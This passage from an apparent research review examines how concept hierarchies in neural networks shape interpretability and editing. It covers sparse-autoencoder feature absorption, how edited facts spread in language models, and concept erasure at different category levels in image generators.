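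Autoencoders often represent general concepts poorly. In feature splitting, one general concept becomes several specific features. A large autoencoder might have separate features for corgis, greyhounds and terriers instead of one for dogs. In feature absorption, the general feature exists but stays inactive when certain specific features are active. A "dog" feature might respond to most dogs but not to corgis, which activate their own feature.

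The corgi at (2, 1, 0) shows why this happens. An autoencoder can rebuild it in two ways:

- It can use a "dog" feature with the vector (2, 0, 0) and a "corgi" feature with the vector (0, 1, 0). The copy is perfect, but two features have to be active.
- It can use a "corgi" feature with the vector (2, 1, 0), which already includes the part for dogs. The copy is just as good, and only one feature is active.

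Training favours the cheaper solution. The "dog" feature then stays off for corgis, although the model still represents them as dogs.

As a result, any edit that works through the general feature misses some members of the category. Suppose a developer switches off the "dog" feature, which subtracts its contribution wherever it is active. A greyhound without a feature of its own goes from (2, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 1) and loses the part that made it a dog. The corgi stays at (2, 1, 0) because the "dog" feature was never active for it. In a safety edit, switching off "weapon" might likewise leave the model's representation of the AK-47 unchanged.

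The developer could instead subtract the "dog" vector from every representation, whether or not the "dog" feature is active. That would move the representation of a corgi away from "dog", but it would do the same to the representation of every chair and teapot. A cleaner solution is to switch off the specific features along with the general one, but the developer would need to know which specific features belong to it.

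Absorption could also change which members of a category an edit misses. An autoencoder benefits most from having separate features for things that come up often, and these are frequently the typical members. An edit to a "weapon" feature might therefore work on crossbows but miss common guns. If a category's representation is instead an average of its members, an edit should affect typical members most.

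### Whether sparse autoencoders find real hierarchies

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested six kinds of sparse autoencoder on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4. For most kinds, they built the hierarchy afterwards from how often one feature was active when another was. They then checked, among other things, whether parent features were more general than their children, whether siblings were alike, and whether a parent was active whenever its child was.

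The hierarchies were mostly shallow. With CLIP, a standard sparse autoencoder produced a hierarchy of about 2,120 features, with only 80 at the third level or below. One method produced no hierarchy. A version trained to rebuild the image both with very few active features and with more of them produced a deeper hierarchy, with about a third of its 3,341 features at the third level or below.

Some groupings made sense. A general feature for birds included a more specific feature for chickens, which in turn included features for roosters, hens and eggs. But the bird group also included angels, presumably because of their wings, and eggs were grouped under chickens even though an egg isn't a kind of chicken. Another general feature, "pool", covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to the wording of the captions that CLIP learned from. Their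 hierarchies are also looser than a taxonomy because they deliberately allow relations such as the one between tennis and a tennis racket. A developer who removed everything under "pool" would also remove billiard tables.

Absorption was the main problem, and it also took a milder form. When parent and child features were both active, the parent was often weaker when the child was stronger. If a corgi activates the "dog" feature at half the usual strength, switching that feature off removes only half of what it should. The methods that reduced full absorption still left this milder form.

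Grandien and colleagues also tested the design of Muchane and colleagues. In that design, a specific feature can only be active when its general feature is, so full absorption can't occur between them. But on images, the features had almost no clear meaning, and the supposedly specific features were usually more general than the ones above them. This doesn't refute the results on text, but it shows that forcing features into a tree isn't enough to make the hierarchy meaningful.

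Even if one feature is always active when another is, the first may not represent a broader concept that includes the second. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for times, such as "today" and "morning", that was weakly active whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" was. By the usual rule, the political feature counted as a child of the time feature. Another feature was active on 20% of all words and had no recognisable meaning, yet it looked like the parent of a great many others.

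Cao and colleagues add a second condition, that the parent's and child's vectors must both point towards the child concept, whose direction they estimate with a separate classifier. The time feature fails this test for political words. A developer who wants to switch off a whole family of features should probably apply both conditions, since switching off a feature wrongly identified as a child would damage something unrelated.

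### A middle level or only a hierarchy

No measurement so far shows a privileged middle level inside a model. Finding one would require applying the same measure at three or more levels, and most studies cover only one or two. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) draws a usable criterion from Rosch's theory, which is that members of a basic category lie close together while neighbouring categories stay far apart. Separation should therefore peak at the basic level.

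Ahn and colleagues measured something close to this, though for another purpose. Their score for how well categories separate rises when members of a category resemble each other and differ from members of neighbouring categories. In all four networks, the score was higher for basic categories (1.64 to 1.82) than for superordinate categories (1.10 to 1.29). Even the network trained only on superordinate labels scored 1.64 for basic categories and 1.23 for superordinate ones.

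That is half of the expected pattern. The data contained no subordinate categories, such as breeds of dog. The score might have been even higher for those, which would mean that the networks simply separate narrow categories better than broad ones. Pictures of bananas also look alike before any training, so some of the difference may come from the photographs themselves.

In the deep hierarchy that Grandien and colleagues found, features became clearly more specific between the first and second levels and changed little below that. This resembles the pattern expected around a basic level, but the levels are counted down from whatever feature is at the top. In the bird example, the top feature is "bird", which Rosch's students treated as a basic category, so the large step falls below the basic level instead of above it.

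## Teaching or editing one fact and tracking what else changes

A model's representations can form a hierarchy without that hierarchy affecting how the model uses a new fact. Researchers can test whether it does by teaching the model one fact, or changing one, and seeing which of its other answers change. These experiments give good evidence that the changes partly follow a taxonomy, but much less evidence about whether it matters what level of the taxonomy the taught or edited concept is at.

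### Eight invented entities

When people hear that robins have sesamoid bones, they expect the same of sparrows but are much less sure about whales. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models extend facts in the same way. They invented eight entities with names like "bisder" and "ruper", and properties like "chubbles bragely". The entities form a tree with two halves, each containing two pairs. Two properties belong to all eight entities, two more to each half and two more to each pair. Each entity therefore shares six properties with its partner, four with the other pair in its half and two with the entities in the other half.

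The researchers continued the training of Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open language models, on ordinary text mixed with invented sentences such as "It is known that bisder chubbles bragely". The invented sentences made up 2% to 4% of the text for 5,000 training steps. The researchers never showed the models the tree or a name for any category.

One entity also had a probe property, which the training text never gave to its partner. Each of the six entities outside that pair had a control property of its own. The researchers then measured how probable the model found each of these properties for the partner, which they call the target. The induction advantage is

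*A* = log *p*(probe | target) − average of log *p*(control | target),

averaged over twelve sentence templates. If a model gives the probe property a probability of 8% and each control property 2%, the advantage is ln 4, or about 1.4. An advantage of zero would mean that the model extends a new property to every entity equally.

The models learned the taught facts best. For the target, they also assigned a clearly higher probability to the probe property than to the control properties. This difference disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties. The shared properties therefore caused the selective spread, which did not require category labels.

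The tree also appeared in the models' representations. The deeper the category two entities shared, the more similar their representations were, as Saxe's theory predicts. A clustering program recovered the whole tree from OLMo 2 1B and nearly all of it from Pythia 160M. The program always produces a balanced tree, so the evidence is in how it arranged the entities. Eight entities fit into such a tree in 315 different ways, and the program didn't find the right one before the models had seen the invented sentences.

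This tests hierarchy rather than a basic level, because each level adds two properties and so features don't cluster at any level. Category utility falls steadily from 0.75 for the halves to 0.63 for the pairs and 0.31 for single entities. The overlap formula for linear models would predict a spread of 1 to the partner, 0.67 to the other pair in the same half and 0.33 to the other half. The induction advantage can't show whether spread falls in even steps like these, because it averages controls from both halves. This would be a good test of a basic level if most of the properties belonged to one level, as in Murphy and Smith's invented tools, and each distance were scored separately.

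### Larger models and old categories

The advantage shrank as the models grew, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters for Pythia and from 1 to 7 billion for OLMo 2. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise each fact separately before they have much need to group the entities. The larger Pythia models did memorise the facts faster. But all sizes were trained on the same amount of data, whereas developers normally give larger models more. Each model also kept its original learning rate, so size wasn't the only difference. If the result holds for much larger models, inserting a fact into one would affect related things less. That would limit accidental damage but leave more of an intended change undone.

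By contrast, later checkpoints, which had already been through more ordinary training, developed a larger advantage. This doesn't contradict the theory that edits spread more widely early in training, because that theory concerns categories the model is still learning, and this tree was new to every checkpoint.

The models lost both the facts and the selective spread within a few hundred training steps after the invented sentences stopped. The researchers also trained these models on a second tree that put the same names into different groups. They learned it less well than models that had never seen the first tree. Examples in the prompt were more effective than this training. When the prompt implied a different grouping from the one in the weights, the models came to follow the prompt after a few repetitions. An edit that moves something to a new category has the same problem as training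 on the second tree, because the model has already learned the old category.

### Membership or resemblance

In the invented tree, members of the same category are also the most similar entities, so the experiment doesn't show whether facts spread by category or by similarity. People seem to use both. Sloman found in 1998 that people extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even though they agree that both are birds.

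Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, asked four small models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" "Daxable" is a made-up word, so the models had no facts about it. Half of the 4,032 pairs joined a category to a true member, and the other half joined it to a non-member chosen to be either very similar to the category or very different from it. By their measures, a headlight is more similar to "vehicle" than a hot-air balloon is, and a bee is more similar to "bird" than a penguin is.

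On average, the models leaned towards "yes" for true members, even when similarity was low. They usually leaned towards "no" for similar non-members, although Llama 3 was an exception on one measure. Within both groups, greater similarity made "yes" more likely. Membership seems to mostly determine whether a property carries over, while similarity affects how strongly it does.

Rodriguez and colleagues then used a training procedure to find the part of a model's internal state that encodes the answer to "is B a kind of A?" They tested it by copying that part from one prompt into another. For instance, copying it from a prompt about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids should change the answer from "no" to "yes". The table shows the range across the four models. In the hard pairs, the item is either a member with low similarity to the category or a non-member with high similarity.

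| Measure | Similarity from word vectors | Similarity from people's odd-one-out choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers that follow the taxonomy | 84% to 90% | 79% to 85% |
| Correlation of "yes" with similarity | 0.26 to 0.42 | 0.59 to 0.68 |
| Interventions that work, mixed pairs | 86% to 90% | 80% to 85% |
| Interventions that work, hard pairs | 81% to 85% | 63% to 67% |

If the copied part carried only category membership, it should have worked about as well on the hard pairs. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are entangled in the models. Some of the drop probably has a simpler cause, because similarity also explained many of the models' ordinary mistakes, and an intervention can hardly produce the right answer where the model tends to give the wrong one. Still, no one has found a part of these models that represents category membership separately from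 similarity.

The result also challenges the assumption, common in tests of edits, that every member of a category should change equally. But the evidence comes from properties stated in prompts, not from edits to a model's weights.

### From pictures of crows to "bird"

Category knowledge from text can also spread to pictures. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) connected an image model that had learned only from pictures to Qwen3 language models. They trained only a small network between them, using yes-or-no questions about 1,216 specific categories, such as crows and koalas, but none about the 53 broader categories that contain them, such as birds and animals.

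The combined models still often correctly classified a new picture of a crow as a bird. The one using the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 78.4 out of 100, while always giving the more common answer would score 39.2. Replacing the language model's learned representations with random ones brought the smaller models' scores close to chance, so the link from "crow" to "bird" must have come from text.

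The researchers then attached names to the wrong pictures. When they swapped names across categories, so that "crow" went with kayaks and "cardinal" with hummus, the score fell to 50.0. When they swapped names only within a category, so that "crow" went with penguins, it stayed at 79.8. In a smaller experiment, they exchanged whole categories, pairing bird names with vegetables, for example. The score was 51.5, which was not reliably different from the 57.5 without the exchange and was well above a baseline of 34.7. The pictures in a category have to resemble each other, but apparently they don't have to show what the names refer to.

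Xu and colleagues also found that the models scored higher on broad categories whose pictures were more alike, while the language model's own knowledge of a category made no detectable difference. Of three levels, such as kitchen tool, tool and hardware, the models did worse on the broadest than on the other two. However, only three categories were at the broadest level, and text may seldom describe a kitchen tool as "hardware". The study therefore shows no special advantage for a middle level.

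A model can also know a category without using it well. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven language models with versions that developers had trained further on pictures. Six of the picture-trained versions did better on text questions that required knowledge of categories. But when the researchers asked directly about categories, for example whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. Similarly, after an edit, a model may state the new category but fail to apply what follows from it.

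### Turning a Labrador into a cat

TAXI, the 2024 test by Powell and colleagues, measures that gap. It contains 976 edits that change the category of 164 subjects, such as making a Labrador a cat or a particular guitar a trumpet. After each edit, multiple-choice questions check the subject's properties. If a Siamese is now a dog, the model should choose "bark" as its sound over "meow", "chirp" and "moo".

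The researchers edited Llama 2, an open model from 2023, by training it further (fine-tuning), by changing its weights with the editor ROME, and by adding a sentence to the prompt, such as "Imagine that a Labrador was a kind of cat".

| Correct answers | Before editing | Fine-tuning | ROME | Prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New category | 3% | 98% | 78% | 100% | not tested |
| Properties that should change | 14% | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
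| Properties that should stay | 78% | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

The edits changed the category much more reliably than the properties. Guessing would get about 25% of the questions right, and the unedited model scored below that because the old property was among the wrong answers. Fine-tuning still did no better than guessing, so it may have weakened the old properties without adding the new ones. ROME and the prompt did produce some inheritance of the new properties.

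The comparison with people is a little unfair to the models. The instructions told the 19 participants that if a parrot were a fish, it would have scales and swim, but the models got no such explanation. The participants' 86% shows the questions have sensible answers, but not how people would revise their beliefs if someone merely told them a parrot is a fish.

TAXI also includes reversed questions, which ask for an example of the new category. After an edit that makes a Labrador a cow, the model has to complete "One type of cow is a …" with "Labrador". Fine-tuning managed this 5% of the time and ROME 10%. Stating the edit in the prompt scored 100%, but probably only because the prompt had just mentioned the Labrador. Editing the weights therefore had almost no effect on which examples the model gave for a category. Such an effect would be a form of upward spread. Language models often fail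 to reverse facts they have learned, so this failure may have little to do with taxonomy.

All these edits move a subordinate, such as "Labrador", from one basic category to another under the same superordinate, so a Labrador that becomes a cat is still an animal. If Rosch was right about where features cluster, most of the features that matter should change at this boundary. But none of the edits moved "dog" itself into another category or changed what "animal" includes, so the results can't show whether edits at those levels spread better or worse. The questions are also only about the edited subject, so the test wouldn't detect whether a poodle became more like a cat when the Labrador did.

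### Does typicality predict how well an edit works?

Powell and colleagues chose two typical and two atypical subjects for each category. For dogs, the typical subjects were the Labrador and the Chihuahua, and the atypical ones were the Pekingese and the Bichon Frise. Atypical subjects took on the new properties slightly more often. With ROME, the rates were 45% for atypical subjects and 40% for typical ones.

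Even this small difference is partly there before the edit. The unedited model already gave 15% of the new answers for atypical subjects and 13% for typical ones. Subtracting those rates gives the effect of editing itself:

| Gain from editing, in percentage points | Typical subjects | Atypical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 9 | 10 |
| ROME | 27 | 30 |
| Prompt | 34 | 33 |

The remaining advantage is modest for ROME and almost zero for the other methods. Typicality may not explain that either, because the typical subjects are also far more common in text, which may make them harder to edit. Powell and colleagues compare the result with earlier findings that rare knowledge is easier to edit. To separate these explanations, researchers would need subjects that are equally common but differ in how many features they share with other members of their category.

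Typicality could have the opposite effect when the edit targets the category. Rodriguez and colleagues' results suggest that similar members inherit a new property of "bird" more strongly, so an edit to "bird" may affect robins more than penguins. An atypical concept could then be easier to change directly but harder to change through its category. No study here tests both effects in the same model, so this combination of the two findings is plausible but untested.

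### Rewriting what a category means

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, edited categories instead of their members. In their test, ConceptEdit, they replaced a category's definition with that of another category, so "publisher" might get the definition of another kind of organisation. They then asked whether instances such as Victoria University Press still belonged to the category. The test covers 452 categories and 8,767 instances.

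The figures for two of the four models show how little the instances moved when edits borrowed the new definition from a related category. MEMIT, a method related to ROME, can make many edits at once.

| Method | Llama 2: accuracy on the new definition | Llama 2: change in instances | Mistral: accuracy on the new definition | Mistral: change in instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 0.7% | 100% | 0% |
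| ROME | 92% | 33% | 96% | 11% |
| MEMIT | 91% | 31% | 95% | 17% |
| Prompt | 89% | 4% | 90% | 0.4% |

Fine-tuning taught the model the new definition perfectly but changed its judgments of category membership for almost no instances. Even the best methods changed only about a third. With an older model, GPT-J, stating the new definition in the prompt gave a score of −18%, meaning that the model accepted more instances as members after the edit than before. These results are consistent with a category word having its own representation, so that editing the word need not change how the model classifies the category's members.

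The right result is less obvious. If someone redefines "publisher" as a very tall building, Victoria University Press is no longer a publisher in the new sense, but nothing about the press has changed. A model could reasonably keep using the ordinary meaning when answering questions about the press. ConceptEdit therefore tests partly whether a model applies a new meaning consistently, and only partly whether its knowledge of the concept's members has changed. A safety edit to "weapon" would aim to change how the model treats particular weapons, and a new definition may be a poor way to do that.

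Wang and colleagues also compared categories at the bottom of their hierarchy with categories in the middle. Some methods succeeded slightly more often at the bottom, but the difference was so small that they saw no need to edit the two differently. This is one of the few comparisons of levels in research on edits. But they counted an edit as successful when GPT-4 judged that the model's own definition had come to resemble the new one, which doesn't measure how many instances changed. The levels also come from a database of things like organisations and buildings, whose middle categories may not be basic ones for people.

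### Tests since 2024

Later researchers have mostly extended these tests to more kinds of consequence. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) describes RelEdit, Niu and colleagues' 2025 follow-up to ConceptEdit, which adds questions that require reasoning about related categories and instances. A method that stores edits in a memory and supplies them in the prompt did well on RelEdit. This is consistent with Sobotka and colleagues' finding that context can override a learned taxonomy. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests whether edits to models that process images carry over to new images of the same concept and to text-only questions about its appearance.

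*ThinkEval* (2025) introduces a stricter standard called deep editing. An edit is deep to *n* steps if nobody can deduce the old fact from the model's remaining knowledge in *n* or fewer reasoning steps. Suppose an edit changes a Labrador from a dog to a cat, but the model retains the facts that Labradors bark and that pets that bark are dogs. Someone could combine those two facts to recover the old category. This matters for safety because a user could recover a removed fact about a weapon in the same way.

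In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) tracked changes upward through hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in four models. For each domain and level, they estimated the mapping from an item's representation to its parent's, and used it to find a direction for each parent. To move Paris from France to Germany, they steered the model by subtracting the direction for France and adding the one for Germany at every layer.

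Steering successfully changed the parent in 12% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and domain. Being able to identify the parent from the representation did not guarantee that steering would work. In Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the right parent for 80% of organisms, but steering changed the model's answer only 12% of the time. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model for which the researchers report this check in detail, random directions of the same size had almost no effect, so the effect of steering depended on the specific directions used.

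Changing an item's parent in a hierarchy should sometimes change the levels above it too. If an edit moves Tokyo from Japan to China, Tokyo should stay in Eastern Asia, but if the edit moves it to Turkey, its region should change to Western Asia. Sakata and colleagues found that changing only the direct parent could produce both kinds of result, though not equally well in every model and domain. At least some upward spread therefore follows the hierarchy. The hierarchy of places relates parts to wholes, while those of organisms and people are closer to ordinary taxonomies.

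In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of levels so far. They had GPT-4o draw up networks of facts in economics, physics, history and biology and sort the items into roots (broad concepts), intermediate items (subtopics and mid-level categories) and leaves (specific things). They then made changes at each level separately in 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, using two methods, AlphaEdit, a recent knowledge editor, and ReLearn, an unlearning method that here replaced old facts with new ones. They tested both the changed facts and facts that should have stayed the same.

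Editing often changed related facts that it should have left alone, especially when the target was near the top of the network. Unlearning, by contrast, usually failed to spread beyond its target. Luo and colleagues also found that higher and more central items were harder to change fully. A developer who edits a broad concept may therefore get both an incomplete change and more unwanted changes to related facts.

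These results are a good reason to expect level to matter in practice, but they don't show that a basic level matters. The differences the researchers emphasise grow towards the top of the network rather than peaking in the middle. GPT-4o's intermediate items also include subtopics, such as a branch of physics, which aren't categories of things the way dogs are. And a broad concept like "energy" is linked to more facts than a specific one and probably appears in far more text, so level, centrality and frequency change together.

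## Erasing concepts from image generators at different levels

Broad and narrow targets should be easier to compare in image generators than in language models, since a picture either contains a dog or it doesn't. Researchers have erased concepts at the broad, everyday and narrow levels from image generators, but mostly in separate studies with different measures.

### What the model should draw instead

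An eraser has to give the model something else to draw. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write the objective that many methods share in roughly this form:

[ε_new(*e*) − ε(*r*)]² + [ε_new(*n*) − ε(*n*)]²

Here *e* is the concept to erase, *r* is its replacement and *n* is a neutral concept. As before, ε(*c*) is the original model's noise prediction when the prompt names *c*, and ε_new(*c*) is the edited model's. Training minimizes the sum. The first term moves the edited model's prediction for *e* toward the original model's prediction for *r*, and the second keeps its prediction for *n* close to the original. Most methods use the same text for *r* and *n*, such as "a photo" or an empty prompt.

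The formula has no terms for the members, siblings or parent of *e*. If the edit changes them, that is because they depend on the same weights.

Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, argue that a model should replace an erased concept with something from the same broader category. If a developer erases Elon Musk and R2-D2, a request for a photograph of Musk should produce another person, and a request for R2-D2 should produce another robot. They tested 11 methods on 18 concepts. When erasing objects, most methods did little harm to unrelated pictures, but many of the edited models stopped following prompts that contained the erased name.

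### Everyday objects and the categories above them

SEE, a benchmark by Saha and colleagues, tests the same six methods at two levels. Most of its 79 objects, such as cars, cups and couches, are basic-level categories. Each object has 64 prompts, one for the object alone and 63 for its variants. The researchers edited Stable Diffusion 1.4, generated four pictures for every prompt and used recognition programs to check what the pictures showed.

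After a method erased an object, the object and its variants still appeared in 23% to 35% of the pictures, down from 92%. Variants probably account for many of the remaining appearances. After "cup" was erased, for example, plain requests for a cup produced one only about 8% to 10% of the time.

All other concepts together fell from 92% to between 53% and 68%, and close neighbours fell further. Erasing "cup" lowered the figure for wine glasses from 91% to between 41% and 48%.

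The researchers then erased the broad categories and requested pictures of their members. The table shows how often a recognition program still applied the broad label to these pictures, and the range across the six methods.

| Erased category | Members before | Members after |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 96% | 92% to 95% |
| Animal | 93% | 90% to 95% |
| Food | 94% | 88% to 94% |
| Furniture | 97% | 89% to 97% |
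| Outdoor | 91% | 89% to 93% |
| Appliance | 91% | 88% to 91% |
| Sports | 88% | 81% to 85% |
| Electronic | 86% | 79% to 81% |
| Accessory | 92% | 75% to 82% |
| Kitchen | 95% | 59% to 66% |
| Indoor | 86% | 57% to 62% |

In seven of the eleven categories, every method left the members above 80%. Erasing "vehicle" hardly affected cars and bicycles, whereas the linear model predicted full downward spread.

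So erasing an everyday object removed most of its variants, while erasing a broad category removed few of its members. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of levels in image erasure, but the comparison isn't fair.

### Problems with the comparison

The biggest problem is that overlap between the words in prompts could produce much the same results as SEE found, even in a model with no hierarchy of concepts. Some of the methods, including UCE and MACE, change the layers that carry the words of the prompt into the picture. An edit that only disabled the word "car" would remove red cars and small cars, because "red car" and "small car" contain that word, but an edit that only disabled "vehicle" would leave cars, buses and boats unchanged, because their names don't contain it.

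Some of Saha and colleagues' examples do look like edits to words. Erasing "green broccoli" left the models unable to draw green handbags, and broccoli has little in common with a handbag apart from the colour in the prompt. Erasing "blue couch" also left them unable to draw a blue chair, though that could be because couches and chairs are both furniture.

The two halves of the benchmark also define success differently. After "car" is erased, the program checks for a car, so a prompt that now produces a bus counts as a successful erasure. After "vehicle" is erased, the program checks for any vehicle, so an edit that turned every car into a bus would score the same as one that did nothing. This standard is stricter than the one for objects, but it is reasonable for safety, since someone who erases "weapon" doesn't want guns to become swords.

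Several of the broad categories aren't taxonomic either. "Indoor" covers books, vases, scissors and teddy bears, and "kitchen" covers bottles and forks. These labels describe where things are usually found rather than kinds of things. The two categories also show by far the largest drops, but a picture of a book might lose the label "indoor" only because the background changed, so these drops are weak evidence of downward spread.

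Erasure can work much better on one object than on another at the same level. After erasure with a method called SPM, cars and their variants still appeared in 81% of pictures, but forks appeared in only 21%. This is partly because the unedited model was already bad at drawing forks, which appeared for 37% of prompts, compared with 95% for cars. A gap remains after adjusting for this, with cars appearing at 85% of their original rate and forks at 57%. Comparing levels therefore requires many targets at each level, preferably ones that the unedited model draws equally well.

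### Members that don't share the word

A better test of downward spread would use members whose names don't contain the erased word. EraseBench, a benchmark from *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025), includes some. In one part, the researchers erased ten everyday animals, such as cat, dog and bear, and then requested what they call paraphrases. Most of these are narrower kinds, such as tabby, beagle and polar bear.

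Four of their five methods also appear in SEE, and both studies report results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. This allows a rough comparison with the erasure of "animal". (ESD is the method of Gandikota and colleagues.)

| Method | Narrower kinds, after erasing a basic-level animal (90% before) | Animals, after erasing "animal" (93% before) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 51% | 94% |
| UCE | 68% | 95% |
| MACE | 38% | 90% |
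| AdvUnlearn | 39% | 93% |

With all four methods, erasing a basic-level animal removed a good part of its narrower kinds, while erasing "animal" removed almost nothing. This is some evidence, within one domain, that downward spread depends on the level of the target.

The evidence still isn't clean. The two studies used different prompts, and SEE applied its stricter standard to "animal". Neither study matched its targets on word frequency. Many of the narrower names also contain the erased word, as "polar bear" contains "bear", and a few, such as "puppy", refer to the same animal at a different age.

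Erasing "cat" reduced tabbies from 99% to between 5% and 56%, depending on the method, and British shorthairs from 90% to between 14% and 64%. Neither name contains "cat", so an edit can spread from a basic category to its members even when their names don't include the category's name.

Sharing the word doesn't guarantee spread either. When UCE erased "goat", plain requests for a goat fell from 37% to 4%, but Boer goats only fell from 94% to 71%. (The low starting figure for "goat" may mean that the recognition program preferred a more specific label.)

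Similarity could still explain the difference between the levels. A tabby resembles other cats much more than a dog resembles animals in general. The word "tabby" also rarely appears in text that isn't about cats, whereas people often write about dogs without using the word "animal". For both reasons, an edit to "cat" should spread to "tabby" more easily than an edit to "animal" spreads to "dog".

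Researchers could separate the word from the category by erasing "gun" and then requesting four kinds of thing:

| | Is a gun | Isn't a gun |
|---|---|---|
| Name contains "gun" | Machine gun | Glue gun |
| Name doesn't contain "gun" | Pistol | Sword |

If erasing "gun" affects everything with that word in its name, machine guns and glue guns should both disappear. If it affects the category of weapons, machine guns and pistols should disappear, but glue guns should stay. The researchers would need to test several examples of each kind and check how similar each one is to "gun" in the model. They could then repeat the test with a broader and a narrower target.

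### Narrow targets and their siblings

Bui and colleagues mostly erased narrower concepts. Their test set, NetFive, has 25 concepts in five groups. The dogs are the English springer, Clumber spaniel, English setter, Blenheim spaniel and Border collie, and the vehicles include the garbage truck and the ambulance. They erased one concept at a time, generated 500 pictures of each of the 25, and counted how often an image classifier's top five labels included the right one.

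Erasing "English springer" reduced generation of that breed to zero. The other four dogs also became much harder to generate, while most of the vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment were unaffected. The other erasures also had strong effects only on concepts close to the target.

The two exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote (a small rooftop structure that holds a bell), which the model drew less accurately whichever concept the researchers erased, including "Taylor Swift", "Van Gogh" and "gun". The unedited model had drawn these two correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most of the others. In a newer version of Stable Diffusion, the vulnerable concepts were the bell cote and the projector.

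This is a problem for any comparison of levels. Narrow categories tend to have rarer names, and a model has probably learned rare things less well. If erasing a narrow concept does more damage to its siblings, that may be because rare concepts are easily damaged, regardless of their level.

Erasing one concept could also damage a second more than erasing the second damaged the first. The overlap formula for linear models can explain this asymmetry because it divides by the size of the erased concept's representation, so the spread from *e* to *j* can differ from the spread from *j* to *e*. A single similarity score for each pair can't explain it. The asymmetry isn't evidence of an effect of level, since it can arise even when neither concept is broader than the other.

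NetFive mixes levels. Its dogs are subordinates, but "saxophone" and "church" are basic-level names, the ones most people would use for those things. An average over all five groups is therefore weak evidence about subordinates.

For ordinary concepts, the "subset–superset" part of EraseBench mostly erases a fairly narrow concept and tests its siblings rather than its parents or children. For example, it tests the guppy after erasing "goldfish" and the golden retriever after erasing "cocker spaniel". The table compares these siblings with the neighbours of the ten everyday animals, such as the tiger for "cat" and the wolf for "dog", across three methods.

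| Method | Neighbours of everyday animals (85% before) | Siblings of narrower targets (92% before) |
|---|---|---|
| MACE | 66% | 67% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64% | 60% |
| Receler | 65% | 37% |

The siblings of narrower targets started higher and lost more with every method. They lost 25 percentage points with MACE, 32 with AdvUnlearn and 55 with Receler, while the neighbours of the everyday animals lost about 20 with each. The direction fits Rosch's account, because subordinate siblings share more features, but only the difference for Receler is clearly larger than the margins of error.

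The list of narrower targets also mixes levels. "Latte" and "cocker spaniel" are subordinate names, but "lemon" and "ice cream" are probably basic-level names for most people. One entry lists the violin as a sibling of the emerald, which must be a mistake.

Within that list, concepts more similar to the erased one were usually damaged more. Erasing "ukulele" reduced acoustic guitars from 96% to between 21% and 78%, depending on the method, and violins from 100% to between 43% and 97%. Guitars fell more than violins with every method. Erasing "goldfish" made guppies rarer with all five methods, while clownfish stayed at 95% or more with every method except Receler.

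Amara and colleagues also requested hot-air balloons and houses after erasing "cat", "goat" or "seal", and these stayed at 100% with all five methods. NetFive shows similar stability for distant concepts. These results are hard to reconcile with the large losses that Saha and colleagues found across everything outside the target. Perhaps prompts for things like a small green wooden banana are easier to disrupt than prompts for a house. Balloons and houses are only two concepts, though, which is too few to resolve the disagreement.

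Even when an edited model can still draw a concept, its pictures of that concept can get worse. Amara and colleagues showed 11 people pairs of pictures from the original and edited models. For concepts that hadn't been erased, the participants mostly preferred the original model's pictures, both for overall quality and for lack of distortions.

### Replacing a concept with its sibling

The replacement's level might matter as well as the target's. Bui and colleagues chose one concept in each NetFive group and erased it with seven replacements: a synonym, two related concepts, the general term for the group, two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt.

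Replacing the target with a synonym did the least damage to other concepts but was the worst at removing the target, because the model is still directed to draw nearly the same thing. Unrelated replacements did about as much damage as the empty prompt. Among replacements that avoided the synonym's failure to remove the target, a close relative, such as the Clumber spaniel for the English springer, preserved other concepts best in all five groups. The general term "dog" did worse.

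The overlap formula may explain this, because the damage it predicts grows with the size of the requested change, δ. A Clumber spaniel presumably looks more like an English springer than a typical dog does, so δ is smaller. If so, siblings make good replacements because they look similar, and their position in the hierarchy has no additional effect.

Bui and colleagues built a method on these results that chooses the replacement automatically. During training, it looks for the replacement *r* that makes the following sum as large as possible, while adjusting the model to make the same sum small:

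[ε_new(*e*) − ε(*r*)]² + λ[ε_new(*r*) − ε(*r*)]²

The first term is large when *r* differs from the erased concept, which rules out synonyms. The second is large when the edit disturbs *r*, which favours close neighbours, and λ sets the balance between the two. The replacement can also be a blend of several concepts. The reported preservation of other concepts is near-perfect. The method gets the benefit of a sibling replacement without using a taxonomy.

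Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SELECT*, use the hierarchy more explicitly. They look for a replacement that has the same parent as the target but lacks its defining features. A language model proposes candidates, and they discard those that call up the same associations as the target. They then choose the candidate that fits most naturally into the original prompts, and add the best of the others to a list of concepts to protect.

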